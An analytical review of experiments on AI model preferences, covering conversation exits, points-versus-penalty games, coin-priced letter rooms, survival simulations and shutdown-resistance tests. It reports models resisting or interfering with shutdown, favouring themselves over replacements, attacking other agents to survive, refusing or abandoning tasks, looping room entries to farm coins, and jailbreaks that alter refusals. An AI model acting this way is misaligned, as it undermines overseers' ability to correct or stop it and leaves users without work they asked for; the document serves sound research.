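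*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared three ways for a model to leave a conversation. The model could call a software tool, write a particular word, or answer a "well-being check" that the researchers inserted after its reply. They tested three smaller models on real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and many more models on BailBench, a set of 1,630 prompts written to cover situations in which models tend to leave.

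The three methods differ in how much output a model could save by leaving. With the tool or the special word, a model can leave without writing any reply. The well-being check comes after the reply, and the model answers it with one of two emoji, so leaving and staying take about the same amount of output. The model can add an explanation in either case. The check is therefore close to a matched-length test, although its wording invites complaints by asking whether the model has felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable.

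All three prompts also told the model that its choice would not affect the rest of the conversation, so a model that understood this had little to gain from leaving. Qwen3-8B often repeated the point in its reasoning, but Qwen2.5-7B didn't always understand it. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes called the tool five to 15 times before answering the user, apparently expecting something to happen. These repeated calls didn't save tokens, but the model may have been trying to avoid the task.

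The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the real conversations, depending on the model and method. Ensign and colleagues think the true range is about 0.06 to 7%. The conversations contained another model's replies, which can make leaving up to four times as common. The well-being check also produced false exits. Of 8,319 cases in which Qwen2.5-7B seemed to want to leave, 1,852 (22%) were misunderstandings. After a request for a translation, for example, it might translate the check instead of answering it.

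On BailBench, where leaving should be more common, the median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for models with publicly available weights. These low rates are evidence against a general tendency to choose the shortest response, at least for the tool and the special word. The evidence is limited because BailBench consists mostly of harmful requests, and a model could save nearly as much output by refusing them.

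Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, help to separate effort from distaste as reasons for leaving. They made Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B refuse less but leave more. The estimated rate of leaving without refusing rose from 0–2% to as much as 34%. Effort could explain this, because leaving is the only short option once a model stops refusing. But Qwen2.5-7B rarely used the tool or the special word in these tests, except with one jailbreak. It left mainly through the well-being check, which came too late to reduce how much it wrote. That fits distaste better than effort, although the jailbreak itself may have prompted it to leave, since jailbreaks are one of the things that lead models to leave ordinary conversations.

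The 34% is also only an estimate. A model that calls the tool may write nothing else, so the researchers couldn't observe whether it would have refused. For the tool and the special word, they multiplied the chance that the model would leave by the chance, measured in a separate run, that it wouldn't refuse. If a model leaves 20% of the time and refuses 60% of the time, the estimate is 20% × 40%, or 8%. The true figure would be zero if the model left only when it would otherwise have refused.

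Some exits are attempts to avoid answering. As a control, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a tool that only produced a random word. The model used this tool to deflect awkward requests, and its reasoning included a wish to "sidestep" giving details. A model can therefore call a tool to avoid answering, even when the tool has nothing to do with leaving.

Models also sometimes stop when they doubt they can do a task well. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, explaining that it could no longer be sure of giving accurate information. Anthropic describes something similar in Mythos Preview. Several internal users reported that the model abandoned a task, saying it was too difficult and that it didn't wish to continue, and still refused after several more exchanges. This explanation combines inability with unwillingness, so it doesn't help to separate them.

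Position bias can make a model leave when it has no reason to. On 59 neutral prompts, the small model Hermes-3-Llama-3.2-3B left 59% of the time when the well-being check listed leaving first and 11% when it listed staying first. Ensign and colleagues consider this model abnormal, but they also found position bias in other models, and in some of them the direction of the bias changed between groups of prompts. Averaging the results from the two orders reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

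In Anthropic's public version of the exit, leaving is no longer the short option. The instructions that Ensign and colleagues quote allow Opus 4 to end a conversation only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning. A model that follows these rules has to write several replies before it can leave, while a brief refusal would take one. Its exits are therefore harder to explain as a way to save output, but they also won't reveal milder objections.

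## Prices charged in coins, points and threats

An opt-out can show whether a model prefers a task to doing nothing, but not how much it would give up to do the task. To measure that, researchers have mostly used lost points, lost coins or threats as deterrents. These exist only in a prompt or a small program, whereas the animal research behind the method uses physical deterrents.

### What crabs and bees will put up with

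An animal can pull away from harm by reflex, without feeling anything, so biologists who suspect that a species feels pain look for behaviour that a reflex can't explain. In a motivational trade-off experiment, they make an animal choose between avoiding harm and keeping something it wants, then vary what it stands to lose. A reflex should depend only on the harm, so an animal that puts up with more harm to keep something better is weighing one against the other.

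Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless they have another to move into. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, reviews an experiment in which he and Mirjam Appel gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells, raising the voltage every two seconds. Most crabs eventually came out. Those in a preferred type of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and those in a less preferred type at 15.0.

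The two types of shell might also conduct shocks differently, which could produce the same gap. A later experiment avoids this problem by varying the smell of the water instead. Only 41% of crabs left their shells when the water smelled of a predator, compared with 80% when it had some other smell and 95% when it had no added smell.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees would put up with heat to get a sweeter sugar solution. Each bee could drink from two feeders with a 40% solution or two alternatives, which held 10, 20, 30 or 40% depending on the group. When all four feeders held 40%, bees took half their meals from the first pair, but only 30% once the researchers had heated that pair to 55 °C. The weaker the alternative, the more willing bees were to use the hot feeders. The bees had learned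 which colour marked which feeders, so they could decide from memory before touching one.

Neither Elwood nor Gibbons and colleagues claim that this proves the animals feel pain. For a test of preference, though, the next shock is a real consequence of staying in the shell, whether or not it hurts the crab.

### A game of points and pain

Language models have no body to shock or heat, so Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, used a stipulated penalty, which exists only as a description in the prompt. The researchers tell a model to get as many points as it can by picking 1, 2 or 3, and it receives the number it picks. They also tell it that picking 3 will make it feel a moment of pain, which they varied from 1 to 10, or in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The model can avoid the pain by picking 2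 and getting one point fewer. In another version, picking 2 brings pleasure.

Nine models from 2023 and 2024 each received every wording 50 times. With no pain or pleasure on offer, every model picked 3 every time. The other results are now mainly of historical interest. When the prompt gave the pain as a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ mostly took three points if the pain was slight and two if it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain. Those two models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always chose points over pleasure.

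To find where a model switches, Keeling and colleagues fit a curve:

log-odds of picking 3 = β₀ + β₁ × (level of pain).

The chance of picking 3 is even (log-odds of zero) when the level of pain equals −β₀/β₁. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β₁ was −2.79, so each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by about 0.06.

The equation needs no λ term for length because "2" and "3" each take one digit. Some models reason before answering, but picking one digit takes no more work than picking the other, so an aversion to output can't cause the switch.

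Refusals support the same conclusion. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of runs when the pain was "extremely intense". It explained its refusals in a sentence or two, which took more output than answering with a digit would have.

However, nobody in this game feels pain or keeps the points. The prompt also tells the model to maximise points, so β₀ combines any preference the model has for points with its tendency to follow instructions. Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models ignored pleasure because they were trained to be helpful, and that some avoided all pain because they were trained to be harmless. If a model switches at level 5, that may only be the level at which one kind of training outweighs the other.

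They also consider a more deflationary explanation, in which a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to imitate a human choice, without being motivated by pain itself. They don't think the behaviour can rule this out, and suggest looking inside the models. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) does this in one model, using the same kind of prompt to trace the decision.

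### Threats of shutdown and deletion

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with penalties that might matter to an AI system. In five scenarios, the penalty for picking 3 was less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earned free time. They tested eight models at 11 levels of each scenario, from 0 (none) to 10, with 50 trials per level. This gave 550 choices for each of the 48 combinations of model and scenario.

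The level had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 combinations (48%). In 16 of these, the fitted curve crossed 50% between 0 and 10, according to the paper's table of results, though the text gives 15. GPT-4o's curves for deletion and oversight are examples of such a result.

| Level of the threat | GPT-4o picks 3 despite a risk of deletion | GPT-4o picks 3 despite oversight |
|---|---|---|
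| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 95% |
| 4 | 47% | 87% |
| 6 | 12% | 68% |
| 8 | 2% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 18% |

These percentages follow from the published coefficients. GPT-4o gives up the third point at a lower level for deletion than for oversight, but the levels aren't comparable. Level 4 is a 40% chance of deletion in one scenario and an unspecified length of oversight in the other, so the curves don't show which threat deters the model more.

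The researchers wanted more than statistical significance, so they also sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the change.

| Pattern | What it requires | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, gradual and steady change | 1 |
| Threshold | At least a medium-sized change, in one direction | 4 |
| Weak | A significant change that is smaller or irregular | 17 |
| No trade-off | Anything else | 26 |

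Mikaelson and colleagues count only the five adaptive and threshold cases (10.4%) as meaningful coherence. The adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro under capability restrictions. Three of the four threshold cases involved deletion (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the fourth was GPT-4o with reduced computing power. They conclude that current systems lack unified preferences. They think many of the choices may instead come from pattern matching or from safety-trained responses to particular threats.

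The count of five is probably too low. Many of the "weak" cases are large effects, including GPT-4o under capability restrictions, where the share of its most common choice varied by 90 percentage points. GPT-4o was rated "weak" there because its choices didn't move in the same direction at every step. With 50 trials per level, chance will often cause such reversals. If a model's true chance of picking 3 falls from 50% at one level to 45% at the next, its measured rate will still rise about a quarter of the time.

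A model can have a preference without showing a trade-off. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same answer at every level of all six scenarios. A model that always takes the most points has a stable tendency to choose them, even if no threat in the experiment is large enough to change its choice.

In the adaptive case, the prompt for capability restrictions describes the threat as losing recent features, such as internet search, but its scale runs from "no shutdown time" to the longest shutdown imaginable. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been responding to either threat.

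### Saving oneself for the next round

A model might avoid shutdown only because it couldn't earn points while switched off. Mikaelson and colleagues tested this by telling models that they were in the final round, after which there would be no more points to earn. If models were protecting future points, they should have become more willing to pick 3.

The models mostly didn't change as the hypothesis predicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked 3 less often than before. GPT-4o became less sensitive to losing computing power, as predicted, but more sensitive to oversight, where its switch point fell from 7.3 to 3.8.

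The researchers see partial support for the hypothesis in GPT-5, whose response to capability restrictions was no longer significant. This is weak evidence, because the coefficient only moved from −0.20 to −0.16 and the follow-up used ten trials per level instead of 50. Even an unchanged coefficient would have been borderline significant with so little data.

The test is sensible, but the original prompt never mentioned later rounds. If the models already assumed they were playing only once, they had no such motive for the extra sentence to remove, and its effect might come from the change in wording.

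### Arithmetic and acting

A model can respond consistently to a penalty that is only described in the prompt without minding it. For instance, it could simply pick 2 whenever the penalty is more than 5. Its choices would then switch sharply at that threshold whether the prompt described pain, oversight or anything else.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the third point when the prompt gave a 40% chance of deleting its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but turned it down at 50%. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as sensible risk assessment. Yet it would be strange for a model that wants to continue existing to accept a 40% chance of deletion for one point that has no use. Its choices make more sense if it was switching at the middle of the scale or didn't believe the threat.

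That rule can't explain all the results. The same model gave up the point at about level 1.4 for reduced computing power and 3.0 for shutdown, so the description mattered as well as the number. In the pain game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also switched when the scale consisted only of words. Simple arithmetic on digits can't explain that switch, though a model could learn from ordinary text that "intense" is worse than "mild". Some models ranked the words incorrectly. Command R+, for example, avoided "extremely intense" pain but accepted "excruciating" pain, as if it were milder.

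The other possibility is that the model is acting. Stories and games often include characters who avoid pain and bargain for their lives, and a model may imitate them. Its answer could then change with the part it plays. Tagliabue and Dung found a similar shift in answers when they asked models to rate 42 statements about their own wellbeing, adapted from a questionnaire for people. Opus 4's average total was 178 on a scale from 42 to 294. It rose to 204 when the prompt also asked for the answer in a code block, which had nothing to do with wellbeing.

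The model answered each statement in a separate conversation, yet its answers under any one wording were consistent with one another. Consistency under one wording is therefore poor evidence that a model would make the same choice if the prompt were worded differently.

### Four rooms of letters

In their main experiment, Tagliabue and Dung had each model carry out part of what it chose. They first asked Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 what they would like to talk about, 300 times each. They then wrote 20 letters for each model on its most common topics, such as consciousness for Opus 4, and put them in one room of a text-based environment. Three other rooms held 20 letters each, one with coding problems, one with repetitive tasks and one with criticism of the model.

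Each session began with a tour that showed the model the first 25 words of every letter. The model could then enter a room, read a letter, return to the hallway or wait. Whenever it read a letter, it automatically wrote a reply. The researchers ran ten sessions per model in each of three conditions. Sessions lasted 20 minutes, or ten for Sonnet 3.7, which usually stopped exploring well before then.

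In the free condition, the model could enter any room without paying. The other two conditions introduced coins after it had read four letters. In the cost condition, it received 200 coins and paid 20 to enter its favourite room (the one devoted to its own interests), 10 for the coding or repetitive-task room, and 2 for the criticism room. In the reward condition, it started with no coins and earned 2 for entering its favourite room, 10 for the coding or repetitive-task room, and 20 for the criticism room. In both conditions, the amounts for the favourite and criticism rooms differed by a factor of ten.

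The table shows the average number of letters that each model read per session.

| Model and condition | Own interests | Coding | Repetitive tasks | Criticism | Share from own interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, free | 4.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 42% |
| Opus 4, costs | 6.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 36% |
| Opus 4, rewards | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 33% |
| Sonnet 4, free | 9.8 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 55% |
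| Sonnet 4, costs | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 28% |
| Sonnet 4, rewards | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7, free | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 26% |
| Sonnet 3.7, costs | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 27% |
| Sonnet 3.7, rewards | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 19% |

The room averages are calculated from the individual sessions, because some of the averages printed for Opus 4 don't match the session data. The largest discrepancy is for coding letters with costs, where the printed average is 3.5 but the sessions average 2.4.

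Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 clearly favoured their stated interests when they could explore freely. Sonnet 3.7 didn't, and in four of its ten free sessions it read exactly two letters in each room, which looks more like working through a checklist than following an interest. Rewards drew both Sonnet models to the room of criticism, but Opus 4 still read slightly more letters about its own interests.

### Were the coins worth anything?

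Tagliabue and Dung think the Claude 4 models showed a strong preference for their own interests even where the share fell to about 25%. They point out that demand for most goods falls roughly in proportion as their price rises, so a room that costs ten times as much should attract very few visits.

That comparison assumes that coins are worth keeping. The models could use coins only to enter rooms, and they had plenty. In the eight sessions with a recorded balance, Opus 4 never finished with fewer than 128 of its 200 coins. A model that liked the letters even slightly had no reason not to pay. The researchers acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend, and that a model might even see a cost as a positive.

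The tenfold price difference also applied to entering a room, not to reading each letter. A model that paid 20 coins and read ten letters paid 2 per letter, the same as one that paid 2 coins and read a single letter of criticism. Sonnet 4 often didn't realise that it could keep reading after paying once, and it also got stuck in loops. Its large drop in letters about its own interests, from 9.8 to 3.8, may therefore be due more to confusion than to a weak preference. Opus 4 read more of these letters with costs than without, and their share of its reading fell only because its reading of other letters rose even more.

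The totals are also hard to interpret because they appear to include the four letters that each model read before coins were introduced. Sonnet 4 never read more than four letters about its own interests in a session with rewards, so it could have read all of them before the rewards began. Opus 4 read more than four such letters in four sessions, so it must have read some after the rewards began. But up to 29 of its 36 letters on these topics could have come before then, leaving as few as seven after. Separate counts for the two periods would show whether Opus 4 kept its preference when criticism earned more coins.

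### The charge of collecting coins

Models earned coins by entering a room, even if they read nothing there. Some found that they could leave and re-enter the room of criticism to collect another 20 coins each time. Sonnet 3.7 finished with 1,150 coins on average, which takes at least 57 paid entries, although it read fewer than six critical letters per session. Sonnet 4 averaged 324 coins, mostly because it earned about 1,000 in each of two sessions. Opus 4 averaged 110.

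Tagliabue and Dung accept that in such cases a model might just be choosing the action with the higher reward, with no preference about letters to weigh against it. They reply that imposing the penalty on entry is standard in animal research, where an animal may have to push through a weighted door to reach food. They add that how much the animal eats once inside shows how much it wants the food, and that a penalty on eating would distort that measure.

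Their main reply is that the three models behaved differently, when all of them should have maximised coins if the task were only about coins. Sonnet 3.7 maximised them without hesitation and called the result a success. Sonnet 4 did so in some sessions and questioned its own motives. Opus 4 described a conflict with its values, and in one session it decided to stop visiting rooms and spent much of the remaining time in the hallway, writing about its own hypocrisy.

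This counts against pure coin maximising as an explanation for Opus 4, which passed up many coins, but it is weaker evidence that the letters held the model back. The three models also differ in how well they handle the environment. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty, so it may have failed to maximise because it hadn't worked out how. The expressions of conflict might come from the way Anthropic trained Opus 4 to talk about itself, and Sonnet 4's misgivings didn't stop it from collecting more than 1,100 coins in one session.

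The best evidence of a preference in this experiment comes from the free condition, which had no coins. In that condition, what Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read matched what they had said they liked. The coins were meant to measure how strong that preference was, but they can do so only if there is independent reason to think the models wanted coins.

### The length of the replies

The rooms rule out effort minimisation less well than the points games do. Tagliabue and Dung edited the letters to a consistent length, but they didn't control or report the length of the replies. A letter about consciousness may invite several paragraphs, while a request to state a fact may need only one line. If so, choosing the letters about consciousness would be evidence against effort minimisation, but it could reflect a preference for long answers, as with the leisure questions.

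The models' record of the session kept only the first 80 characters of each reply, so they couldn't look back to see which room had made them write the most. Reply length could still have affected the results, because every session had a time limit and long replies left less time for other letters.

Output length is most important as a confound when models were collecting coins. Entering or leaving a room takes a short command, but reading a letter requires writing a reply. Sonnet 3.7's loop in and out of a room earned the most coins and also avoided the longest output, so either could explain it. A version that gave coins for each reply and fixed the reply's length would separate the two explanations.

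In their one check on length, the researchers asked models what they would most like to discuss and added that the model would have 500 tokens to do it. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 named much the same topics as they did without that addition. This suggests that expected length has little influence on what these models say they like, but the researchers didn't run the same check on which letters the models chose to answer.

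## Staying alive in simulations and shutdown tests

In the points games, the threat of deletion was only a sentence in the prompt. In a simulation, the program can carry out the threat on a character that the model controls, removing the character when it runs out of energy. Researchers can then count how often a model's characters survive, but that count may not measure how much the model wants to stay alive.

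### Trying and succeeding

The count combines two things. If an agent that doesn't try to survive always dies, then

chance of surviving = chance of trying × chance of succeeding when it tries.

An agent that always tries to survive and succeeds 40% of the time survives in 40% of runs, and so does an agent that tries in half of runs and succeeds in 80% of those attempts. Running more trials won't tell the two agents apart, but making survival easier will.

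| Hypothetical agent | Tries | Succeeds when it tries | Survives | Survives if every attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen but clumsy | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Half-hearted but skilled | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |

Only the chance that an agent tries to survive could reflect a preference, and the simple choice model describes only that chance. Even a high rate of trying doesn't show that the agent wants to survive. It may try because the prompt seems to ask for it, or because it can't finish a task once it is dead.

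The relationship between skill and survival reverses when doing nothing is safe. A confused agent that never leaves its starting point then outlives a skilled one that takes risks, so incompetence looks like self-preservation.

### A world that runs on energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation from the 1990s in which agents compete for food on a grid. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini from OpenAI; Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google.

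The world has 30 by 30 cells, and an agent sees only the area around it. At each step, it uses one unit of energy to stay where it is or two to move. Reaching a food source gives it 50 units. It can also spend 150 units to reproduce, share energy with a nearby agent, or kill that agent and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

The prompt explains these rules but sets no goal, so Masumori and Ikegami attribute survival-oriented behaviour to habits that models absorb from human writing. But the prompt isn't entirely neutral. At every step, the model sees its energy level, a list of its descendants and its age, labelled "steps survived", all of which it could take as clues about what counts as doing well.

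An early test with a single agent shows how much success can vary for reasons unrelated to motivation. All the models gathered two to three times as much energy when the program gave them the coordinates of nearby objects as when it drew a map in text characters, presumably because the coordinates made food easier to find, not because they made the models keener to live. Masumori and Ikegami used coordinates in all the later experiments, which reduces the problem, but some models may still read them better than others.

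In another experiment, agents run by GPT-4o mini reproduced without being told to. Most did so when they had only slightly more than the 150 units required, which left them close to starvation and was therefore a poor way for an individual to stay alive. The prompt lists reproduction among the available actions, so a model trying out its options could reproduce without having any drive to.

### Two agents and no food

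Masumori and Ikegami created a direct conflict by putting two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps, and one that kept moving could last about 10. Killing the other agent early would roughly double that time. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83% of trials.

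The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. In the results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, although the paper's text describes the opposite change. Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time.

These percentages come from very few trials. The paper doesn't give the number, but the averages and standard deviations in the table fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time.

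Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression came from a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. The drop does count against the idea that GPT-4o attacked because it thought it was in a game. But the added sentence changed nothing about energy or death in the simulation, so a survival instinct would explain the drop only if GPT-4o took death seriously under one prompt and not the other. The sentence is at least as likely to have changed the kind of story the model was continuing, from a desperate struggle to a friendly game.

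The attack rate doesn't measure a model's wish to survive. In a world without food, a model can gain energy only by attacking or receiving a gift, so it might attack just to play well by the stated rules. A model that does value its survival might still refrain because its training discourages killing.

### Treasure behind a lethal zone

In the last experiment, the researchers told agents to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition but crossed a poison area in the other, where the prompt warned that an agent stepping on poison would "die soon".

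| Model | Complies on the safe path | Complies when poison is in the way | Attacks when starving | Attacks when starving in a "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
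| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 50% | 0% |

The safe path is a useful competence check. Seven of the eight models always complied when there was no poison, so they could evidently read the coordinates and walk north. When there was poison, three of those seven complied only a third of the time. With six trials, one drop of that size could be due to chance, but three are unlikely to be.

GPT-4o mini is different because it complied only half the time on the safe path. If it was equally able to walk north in both conditions, its 33% compliance with poison implies that it tried in about two-thirds of trials (33% ÷ 50%). Counting every failure as a refusal would double its apparent reluctance, from about one-third of trials to two-thirds. The estimate is fragile, since the difference between 50% and 33% is one trial in six.

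Masumori and Ikegami also counted sideways and backward moves near the poison as hesitation, which they interpret as a sign that the agent was weighing the risk. GPT-4o mini averaged 11.3 such moves with poison and 9.3 without it, so most of what looks like fear in this model is probably confusion. Claude 3.5 Haiku complied as rarely as GPT-4o mini when there was poison, but averaged only 1.0 such moves.

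Crossing the poison may not have achieved anything. The three models that always complied moved an average of 6.7 steps north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. This suggests that the poison killed them on the way, although the paper doesn't specify how fast it acts. An agent that expects to die before it reaches the treasure has no reason to go, whether or not it wants to live. A test in which the poison killed the agent only after it had collected the treasure would rule out this explanation.

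Ordinary caution could also explain the results. Someone who sends an agent on an errand and adds that the route is deadly may want it to turn back. The models that walked into the poison may have taken the same sentence to describe a danger they had to accept.

Effort minimisation is a weaker explanation. At every step, whether it moved or stayed, the model had to fill in the same form with a summary, its thoughts, an action, a message and a memory. Staying put saved simulated energy but didn't clearly shorten the output. But the thoughts had no fixed length, and the researchers don't report how much the models wrote in each condition.

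The experiments support the claim that a warning of death changes what some models do. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) goes further and cites the simulation as evidence of a tendency toward self-preservation. If one survival drive explained the models' behaviour, those that attacked when starving should also have avoided the poison. GPT-4o did both, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials and always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly avoided the poison but gave away energy when it was starving.

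### Shutdown before the work is done

*When AI Says It Feels* also describes how a model might avoid shutdown without valuing its own existence. A system trying to finish a task may resist because it can't finish once it is off. Much of the recent dispute about shutdown is over whether this fully explains the resistance.

The dispute began in 2025, when Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI agents a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some agents interfered with the shutdown and kept working. According to Palisade's *Help keep AI under human control*, some did so even though the researchers had explicitly told them not to.

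An aversion to output can't easily explain this resistance, because an agent could comply with one short command, while resisting meant taking extra steps and then doing the remaining problems. Competence is a more important confound because the original study counted only successful interference, so an agent that tried and failed looked the same as one that complied. The study's figures are therefore the chance that an agent tried to interfere multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeded.

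Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda used a stricter measure in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt the environment and counted an agent as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately after the announcement. This measure catches failed attempts at resistance, but it also counts harmless behaviour, such as trying to submit answers early, as non-compliance. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

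| Instructions and timing | Gemini 2.5 Pro complies at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with a shutdown announced partway | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after it submits its answers | 100% |

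OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, across 500 samples per model. Full compliance in 1,000 samples puts the likely rate of resistance below about 0.3%, though it doesn't rule resistance out.

The Google DeepMind researchers also read Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever Gemini had advance notice of the shutdown and failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The researchers conclude that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Written reasoning can be a poor guide to why a model acts, but compliance rose when they clarified the priority, which supports their conclusion.

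The version with shutdown after the task is the best test of a wish to keep running, because once the agent had submitted its answers, staying on would no longer help it finish the work. A strong survival drive should still have produced some resistance, but the agent showed none. A weak drive might not have led the agent to resist, because complying was also the shortest response and the one it had been instructed to give. The researchers accept that their results do not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

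The threat of being wiped and replaced is less informative than it looks because the researchers added it only where clear instructions had already brought compliance to 100%. A model that always follows clear instructions will do so even if it slightly prefers to survive. Adding the threat to the version with 84% compliance would have left more room for a difference to appear.

In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that explicit instructions don't remove the underlying problem, because a model may understand that staying on helps it achieve its goals and still give more weight to an instruction to shut down. One of the researchers replied that a model might resist because shutdown would stop a particular task, or because training has made it try to preserve itself whenever it can. The researcher argued that the first explanation is enough to account for the results, but didn't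 claim that the results rule out the second. The reader wasn't persuaded that the distinction matters for safety, since the same reasoning applies to almost any task. That is a fair point about risk, but staying on only to finish maths problems isn't evidence that a model prefers its own survival.

### Palisade's reply

In follow-up work, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their environment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They consider this further evidence that behaviour in the test depends heavily on wording. It also means that an instruction that seems clear may not be clear enough. In February 2026, Palisade reported resistance by a model controlling a robot. In simulated trials, explicit permission to shut down again made resistance less common but didn't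 eliminate it.

The two groups disagree less about motives than this exchange suggests. In its summary of the work, Palisade Research says the models resist shutdown so they can keep pursuing their goals, and suggests that current training produces models that "go hard" at tasks. It doesn't claim they fear shutdown. It also says that most behavioural research gives only existence proofs, which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but reveal little about when or why. The groups differ more over how reassuring it is that a prompt can remove the behaviour.

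Tests built around other threats have similar weaknesses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, found two studies of self-preservation and rated their evidence as consistently but weakly positive. One of them tested 16 models in a crisis where a model could protect its goals only by doing something harmful. According to the review, this design may elicit problem-solving, and role-play and instruction-following are also possible explanations.

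### One upgrade, seen from two sides

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that avoids the conflict between a task and a shutdown. A model judges whether a company should replace one AI system with another. It sees the same test scores both times it answers, first as the deployed system that faces replacement and then as the candidate that would take over.

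The researchers generated 1,000 such cases. Each gives scores on three to five standard tests, and the candidate's average is up to five percentage points higher. The wording varies, with 24 system prompts, 35 user prompts and 73 ways of asking for a decision. Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups.

| As the deployed system | As the candidate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | The upgrade is worth it |
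| Keep | Keep | The gain is too small to justify switching |
| Keep | Replace | Self-preservation bias |
| Replace | Keep | The model argues against itself both times |

The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in the third group. A model that never recommends an upgrade can still score zero if it gives the same answer in both roles.

Random answers can raise the rate too. A model that flipped a coin each time would score 25%, but it would land in the fourth group equally often. Subtracting one from the other removes this kind of noise, because

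third group − fourth group = chance of "keep" as deployed − chance of "keep" as candidate.

Migliarini and colleagues describe the fourth group as extremely rare, so coin flips can't account for most of the scores.

Across 23 models, the rate ranged from 3.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for the non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 18.5%. According to the paper's abstract, most instruction-tuned models exceed 60%, but only five of the 23 do in its results table. The median is 41.6%, which is still far from consistent.

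### Do two roles remove the other explanations?

The design handles unequal output well. Neither answer commits the model to any work, and if "keep" were slightly easier to justify than "replace", the advantage would apply in both roles and mostly cancel out. Migliarini and colleagues call the result a revealed preference, but it is a stated preference by the definition used here, because nobody keeps or replaces the model because of its answer.

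Simple incompetence mostly cancels out too, since a model that can't compare two sets of scores should have the same trouble in both roles. But reasoning still affects the result. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b from low to medium to high, its rate fell from 69.8% to 54.8% to 37.9%. Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% without reasoning and 41.6% with it. Favouring itself may be partly a lapse that a model corrects when it thinks for longer. The researchers acknowledge that more reasoning may instead help a model work out what is being tested. In either case, the amount of output a model produces in answering affects how strongly it appears to favour itself.

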